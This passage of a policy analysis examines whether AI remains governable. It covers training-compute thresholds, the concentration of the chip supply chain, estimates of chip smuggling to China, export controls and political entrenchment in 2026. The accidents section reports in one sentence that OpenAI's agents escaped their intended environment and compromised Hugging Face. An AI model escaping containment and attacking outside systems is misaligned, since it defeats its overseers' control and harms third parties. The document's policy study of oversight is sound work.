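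Prices per token (a short piece of text) fall much faster. Scher calculated that they fall by a factor of 37 or 82 a year, depending on how he combined the figures, and he quotes an OpenAI estimate of 40. These figures overstate the saving because newer models often write far more before they answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about as much per token as the older Qwen2.5-72B, but it is more expensive to run because it uses many more tokens.

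The most recent estimate of this kind is lower, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year (range 1.5 to 7.5) before any gain from better hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derived it by combining one estimate for using models with three for training them. Uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's answer to whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or researchers.

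Hardware for running AI may now be improving faster than the usual measure, price per FLOP, suggests. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which price per FLOP leaves out.

Copying probably explains much of the fall in usage prices too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that as the best models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then take over work that used to need a large model. In July 2026, Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the price of frontier models.

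### How long a fixed threshold stays meaningful

The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. The table shows how much improvements in training methods have weakened the European threshold in the 16 months since August 2025, when developers first had to comply. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 achieves as much as a run of 10^25 × *a*^(16/12) FLOP would have in August 2025.

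| Yearly fall in compute needed | August 2025 equivalent of a 10^25 run | Threshold needed to cover the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 4.3 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4.3 × 10^22 |

If Anson Ho's best guess of 10 times a year is right, a developer can now match a model that would have exceeded the Californian threshold in August 2025 while staying below the European one. At the slowest rate, the European threshold is now a little over a third as strict as it was originally.

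Forethought argues that scale dependence makes a fixed cap on training last longer than the usual figures imply. If most new methods help only in larger runs, developers held below the cap gain little from them, and governments have less need to restrict research. This argument is strongest for a worldwide cap, such as the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The European threshold does not stop anyone from training larger models, so developers below it can still copy from models above it.

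A threshold meant to identify the largest developers lasts much longer than one meant to catch a particular capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs use more than 10^26 FLOP and are growing by a factor of about 5 each year. The leading companies are therefore moving further above the European threshold, which will keep covering them as long as they train this way. A chip shortage like the one in 2026 may slow the growth in the number of smaller developers who cross it.

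Falling usage prices indirectly weaken a threshold on training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10 times more training compute. These models do extra computing when they are used, which a training threshold does not count. As use gets cheaper, more people can afford to run a model below the threshold for long enough to get results that once required a model above it.

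## Where AI chips are made and held

Officials can enforce a limit on training compute only if they can find the chips. This is easier while few companies can make them and few own them. A government can therefore watch the number of independent suppliers at each stage of production and the amount of computing power whose owner or location it doesn't know.

### From lithography to data centres

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A chip factory uses these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies, sits beside the logic dies and supplies them with data. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips and pay others to make them. Most of the finished chips go to large data centres.

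The table lists the main firms at each stage. The shares for fabrication and memory come from *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous web page, so they are only a rough guide. The five designers listed account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*.

| Stage | Main firms | Their share | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1: ASML | All | Netherlands |
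| Fabrication | 1: TSMC | Over 90% of advanced AI chips | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2: SK Hynix, Samsung | About 80% | South Korea |
| Chip design | 5: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Large majority | United States (4), China (1) |
| Ownership of chips in use | 5: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025 | United States |

A second supplier of EUV machines would probably weaken control the most. With its own machines, a country could build advanced factories without permission from the Netherlands or anyone else. A new chip designer changes much less, because it usually still needs TSMC. Shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Anyone who measured concentration by Nvidia's market share would have wrongly concluded that control was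 weakening, since the number of factories that could make such chips had hardly changed.

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. He notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, so the spread of lithography should give more warning than most signals.

### Who holds the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent. Companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell.

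The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although its compilers believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used similar data from Epoch AI, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The dataset also excludes small clusters by design. It includes only systems that, when they started up, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. By March 2025 the leader had 200,000 chips, which put the cutoff at roughly 2,000. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, so such a survey could miss almost all the clusters its inspectors would have to look for.

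Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips firms have sold and who bought them. It counts the chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same theoretical speed. By its estimate, the five American companies in the table increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a separate estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

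These records have gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of chips under "Other". It also tracks who owns a chip, not who uses it or where it is, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated "Other" by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total. That is more than its central estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China.

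Large sites are much easier to follow. According to Epoch AI, the biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Satellite images also reveal sites whose owners publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023 to the first working building in June 2025, which gave outsiders 20 months' notice. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 5 per cent of Colossus 2's total.

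### Share and absolute number

High concentration does not guarantee control, because a treaty can fail if it misses even a tiny share of the chips. The calculation below estimates how many H100s a developer would need to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about the scale of the largest runs, in 100 days. It assumes that each H100 achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed, which is about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training.

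Chips needed = 10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 29,000

The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If inspectors had accounted for 99.8 per cent of them and a single developer held the rest, that developer would still have had enough for one such run.

The untracked amount also grows with the industry. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the end of 2025, 3 per cent of the total stock was 660,000 H100-equivalents. If the stock grows at the same rate as sales, 3 per cent will be 4.1 million two years later. Even if better tracking halved the untracked share in that time, the untracked amount would triple. The useful indicator for a ban on dangerous training is therefore the absolute amount of untracked compute, especially the largest amount that one organisation could bring together.

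The share of compute held by the largest companies is a better indicator for licensing, which works as long as those companies hold most of the compute and the government can regulate them.

### Estimates of smuggling

The best-studied untracked chips are those that reach China in breach of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips by the end of 2025, equal to about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. Some of the chips may never have reached China, and other shipments have probably gone unnoticed.

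Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adjusts for both problems. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. CNAS (2025) and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made earlier estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
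| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's range is wide largely because no one knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes the share is between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

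Trade statistics are also consistent with large-scale smuggling of servers into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The statistics do not show which chips the servers contained.

How much smuggled chips matter depends on who is looking for them. The Chinese government may know the location of chips that the US government has lost track of. If both governments joined a treaty, China could declare these chips, but it would be hard to convince American inspectors that the list was complete.

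### What China can make itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In a comparison with Nvidia updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much compute. The gap in usable compute is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip's capacity unused.

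Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and most of the remainder rely on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei's output keeps rising in 2027, either Chinese memory makers are increasing production faster than expected or foreign memory is still reaching Chinese firms.

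CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2025. Industry analysts expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei could then make nearly 1 million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese HBM, which would be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Although the share is small, a million H100-equivalents is about two-thirds of Colossus 2's present capacity. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or eight to twelve times that capacity. Nvidia would probably still be far ahead, and an American policy of keeping the lead could still be succeeding. But a worldwide limit on training would by then depend on the Chinese government's cooperation, whatever the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments did.

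Progress in lithography is slower. Export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. Until then, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC probably won't be able to pack transistors more densely than a 5-nanometre process allows, which is about half the density that TSMC offers. Huawei's latest chip has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

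### The controls in force

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the restrictions several times. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy and began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that applicants must show that the sales will not reduce the supply available to American customers.

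That condition could be hard to meet while memory is scarce. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which use the same memory. Each H200 exported would then deprive American customers of 1.7 times its processing power. The calculation assumes that memory makers can't increase supply in response.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent the restricted chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned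 buyers, and tightens the checks that chip factories must make on unfamiliar customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on shipping. Measured against that aim, the response took just over four years, counted from the first controls on the chips themselves. Once officials had decided on the rule, they introduced it quickly because the Commerce Department already had the legal power and could make it effective on the day of publication.

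Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before, an extra six months between models would add three months to Moonshot's average lag. The overall open-weight lag would grow by less if other developers released good models in between.

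This forecast is attributed to unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule allows for licences. But other evidence suggests that Moonshot is short of chips. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

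### Do the controls buy time or create competitors?

When the United States refused to sell them armed drones, some buyers turned to Chinese manufacturers, and critics expect chip controls to have the same effect. A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to adapt its software to Huawei's. Huawei then learns from demanding customers, which helps it improve its next chip and attract more customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

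It is unclear how well Chinese chips work for training large AI models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

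The controls increase demand for Chinese chips, but they also restrict the machines and memory needed to make them. Drone makers, by contrast, could find most of what they needed elsewhere. The evidence so far suggests that the controls on lithography and memory have slowed the switch to Chinese chips more than the controls on finished chips have encouraged it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

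Relaxing the controls might not remove China's incentive to replace American chips with its own. In July 2025 the United States lifted its ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. China apparently wants its own chip industry whether or not American chips are for sale.

However, the controls have gained much more time in hardware than in capability. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind, but the best Chinese open-weight models have been only months behind the frontier. Chinese developers have closed most of the difference with rented or imported chips, efficient methods and perhaps distillation. The controls have probably done more to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve, and how often they can train a large model, than to keep any particular capability out of China.

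### Training over many sites

All these controls are easier to enforce if a large training run needs a large data centre. Distributed training could remove that need if the separate sites were small enough for inspectors to miss.

The largest such run that Barnett cites trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Two rules of thumb give its approximate compute: training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and developers often use at least 20 tokens per parameter.

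6 × 72 billion × 1.44 trillion tokens = 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 and at least 160 times smaller than the largest conventional runs. The true figure could be several times higher if the developers used more text.

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so distributed runs catch up only if they grow faster than that. At an illustrative rate of tenfold a year, they would take over seven years to reach the frontier but only 2.2 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The shorter time is the relevant one for a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, and better algorithms would shorten it further.

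Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or limiting their memory. Barnett warns that lower limits make tracking harder and more intrusive, because inspectors have to deal with many more owners.

Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect companies to spread training over several locations because no single site can supply that much power. Each location would still be an enormous data centre with a known owner, so distributed training is not always a sign of lost control. A rise in the scale of training across small clusters would be a more useful warning, but an indicator that counted every multi-site run would obscure it.

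## Signs of economic and political entrenchment

Nobody can directly measure whether a government is still willing to restrict AI, so the evidence comes from surveys, company accounts, lobbying records and votes. In 2026, most of the quantities that should make AI harder to restrict went up, but so did support for restricting it.

### Use and dependence

A window for governing AI would close if so many firms, hospitals and public services depended on it that no government would accept the disruption of withdrawing it. The main surveys measure use rather than dependence, and they give different estimates of how common use is.

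The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) shows the share rising from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares this survey with two others that give much higher figures, one by the consultancy McKinsey and one based on payments recorded by the company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

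| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms that actively use AI, according to their executives | 69% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI for something | Nearly 90% |

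The Census series is the best of these for following a trend, because each round goes to 200,000 businesses of all sizes. But its comparable figures go back only to November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question to cover any business function (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Ramp figure is easier to misread, because it covers only businesses in Ramp's records. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) presents it as the share of all businesses.

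Personal use is also widespread. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent said they used it daily. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. The two totals overlap because many people use both.

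People may still be able to manage without AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. However, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey predates the strongest models of 2026, so dependence may have grown since.

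A better test of entrenchment is to take AI away and see how users cope. The US government did this twice in 2026, on a small scale. Early in the year, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove limits on using its model Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave its staff and contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some military users were slow to comply because they hoped the dispute would be resolved. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that replacing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

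The Pentagon had planned to stop using Claude by the end of August but did not finish until around the start of October, because the model was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). By then the Pentagon had expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The episode shows that a large organisation can give up one supplier within about seven months, but not that the Pentagon could give up AI.

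The second test was the June order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon, and it disabled both models for all customers the same day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. But Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days when the order came, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would be a much stronger test.

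Dependence also matters more for some policies than for others. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would let a hospital keep running a model it already relied on. High use is therefore a sign that a ban on using AI is becoming impractical, but a weaker sign that a ban on training more capable models is. Regulators could measure dependence more directly by asking hospitals, banks and public agencies to practise working without AI, and recording how long they could keep going.

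### Money already committed

Investment closes the window for governing a technology when a restriction would cause losses that a government is unwilling to impose. The largest published figure is Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that an amended November filing for the company's planned share listing disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments.

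Anthropic could avoid some of its $895.4 billion in AI commitments. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be cancelled, and some payments run to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

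Commitments without such conditions: 895.4 − 213.8 = $681.6 billion

Third-quarter revenue at an annual rate: 16.96 × 4 = $67.8 billion

At that rate, the firmer commitments equal about ten years of revenue, and the payments due in the next year slightly exceed a year's revenue. Anthropic has to keep growing to meet them, so it and its suppliers have a strong reason to oppose any rule that would reduce its sales.

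The total of Anthropic's commitments has limits as an indicator of entrenchment. It covers one company at one date, so it shows no trend. It may also overstate how much a restriction would disrupt, because companies can renegotiate contracts and many of the chips could run existing models even if a government limited training. Nor does the total show who would bear the loss. Data-centre owners may have borrowed against Anthropic's promises, and if banks and pension funds hold that debt, restricting AI could threaten the wider economy. The amount of such debt, and who holds it, would be a better measure of entrenchment than the total.

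### Lobbying and elections

Companies' political influence would close the window for governing a technology if it let them repeatedly block rules that most voters wanted. AI companies' spending on lobbying is easy to count, and it is growing. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta, which is not in that total, spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), though it lobbies on much besides AI.

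AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

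That money served different aims. Leading the Future, funded largely by investors and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. It spent about $15 million supporting a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, which contradicts an AI safety campaigner's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Total spending therefore overstates the resources of regulation's opponents.

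The spending did not reliably win elections either. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores, who lost his primary to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

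Success rates are a poor measure of influence, because a group can raise its rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Published spending records may also not show who received the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding that the Leading the Future network sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware.

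POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm. If such bills kept failing despite support from most voters, that would be better evidence that the window is closing than any amount of spending.

### Support for restraint, and what binds

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

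AI companies' support for a slowdown is conditional on their competitors slowing down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree that a slowdown is needed, although each would fall behind if it slowed down alone. A company can therefore sincerely favour a rule for everyone and still race until the rule exists.

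In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation for the leading developers. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

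David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. The charge is plausible because Anthropic could pay for evaluators more easily than a new company could. But the waiting period would mainly delay developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The details of a bill would help settle the matter. Exempting small developers would make capture less likely, but it would leave more of them unsupervised as training gets cheaper.

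Anthropic's support also had limits. In response to the June order, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but it objected to the order's use of that power. It is much easier for a company to endorse a future law than to accept a restriction on a product it already sells.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. The accord is voluntary, but its deadlines at least let outsiders check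 whether the companies meet their commitments.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

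On 3 November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. This is strong evidence that the industry can lose votes, but weaker evidence that voters support limits on AI. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Someone worried about water or electricity bills might accept the same data centre elsewhere.

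| Event in 2026 | Legal force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| June: US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding | Took two models offline for up to three weeks |
| July: "Pacing the Frontier" | None | Asked the government to develop tools |
| September: White House accord | Voluntary | Safety teams and auditors due by 31 December |
| 3 November: data-centre votes | Local | Can restrict construction in particular areas |
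| 9 November: Paris Call | Voluntary | Promises testing, with no deadline |
| November: Amodei's proposals | None unless enacted | Would allow the government to block training |
| 19 November: US rule on remote access to chips | Binding | Requires licences for some data centres that serve Chinese companies |

Both binding federal measures in the table used existing export-control powers, and neither limits what American companies may train. The June order shows that officials can still act against a leading company within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Recalling a closed model was therefore politically possible in the summer of 2026, but support for a binding limit on training had produced only letters and proposals.

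### Does the will arrive as the means decline?

If the same advances both alarm people and make a technology easier to copy, political support for controlling it will grow as controls become less effective. AI seemed to follow this pattern in 2026. Calls for restraint multiplied between June and November, and over the same months an open-weight model caught up with Mythos 5.

One year is too short to establish a connection, because any two growing things will appear to move together. Some technical means also improved, because the largest data centres became bigger and easier to find.

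The four earlier cases give the idea little support. Supercomputers fit it best, because Congress tightened the controls after the machines had become harder to track. With encryption and large drones, the US government gave up restrictions as they became less effective, so the will to regulate and the means of doing so declined together. The recombinant DNA bills failed while there were still few private laboratories to inspect, so the will disappeared before the means did.

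Support for restraining a technology seems to depend on whether people see the harm. Congress acted on supercomputers after American machines had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, whereas the epidemic that people feared from recombinant DNA never came. Parson's environmental examples fit the same pattern. If so, support for restraining AI could fade after a few years without visible harm, even as the technology continued to spread, and both windows would close.

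Researchers would need two yearly data series on the same policy option to test the idea properly. For a limit on training, one could measure public support for that limit. The other could measure the most untracked compute a single developer could assemble, as a share of what a dangerous training run would need. The evidence would favor the idea if both rose over several years and legislatures passed binding limits only after inspectors could no longer enforce them. The idea would be wrong if a major government adopted an enforceable limit in time, or if public support fell as untracked compute grew.

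Surveys could also test whether using AI weakens people's support for regulating it. If it does, people who use AI daily at work should be less willing to restrict it than similar people who rarely use it. Gallup already asks about both use and attitudes, so asking the same people both questions every year could reveal a change before it affected an election.

### Accidents and political windows

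The American political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" in a different sense. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three streams that develop largely separately: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists have prepared, and politics, which includes the public mood and election results. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon after. To restrain a technology, a government needs a policy window to open while the governance window is still open.

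An accident can open a policy window by drawing attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought that a crisis seldom does this alone and usually has to reinforce an existing concern. The events of 2026 are consistent with his view. The employees had already raised concerns in their July letter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development. The White House accord followed in September.

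Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, although voters had many other reasons for their choices. Legislators could take up proposals such as Amodei's plan and the draft treaty, so all three of Kingdon's streams are present to some degree. Whether the new Congress passes a binding law will be a better measure of political will than further statements of support.

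Waiting for an accident before regulating a technology is risky, because some measures may no longer be possible by then. If someone caused a disaster with an open-weight model, the public might demand a recall that no government could carry out. Legislators might also concentrate on preventing a repeat of the same accident. A law about containing agents during testing, for example, would do little about untracked chips. Kingdon's account suggests preparing the more useful measures in advance, since a policy window may close before anyone can draft a law or build the equipment to enforce it.
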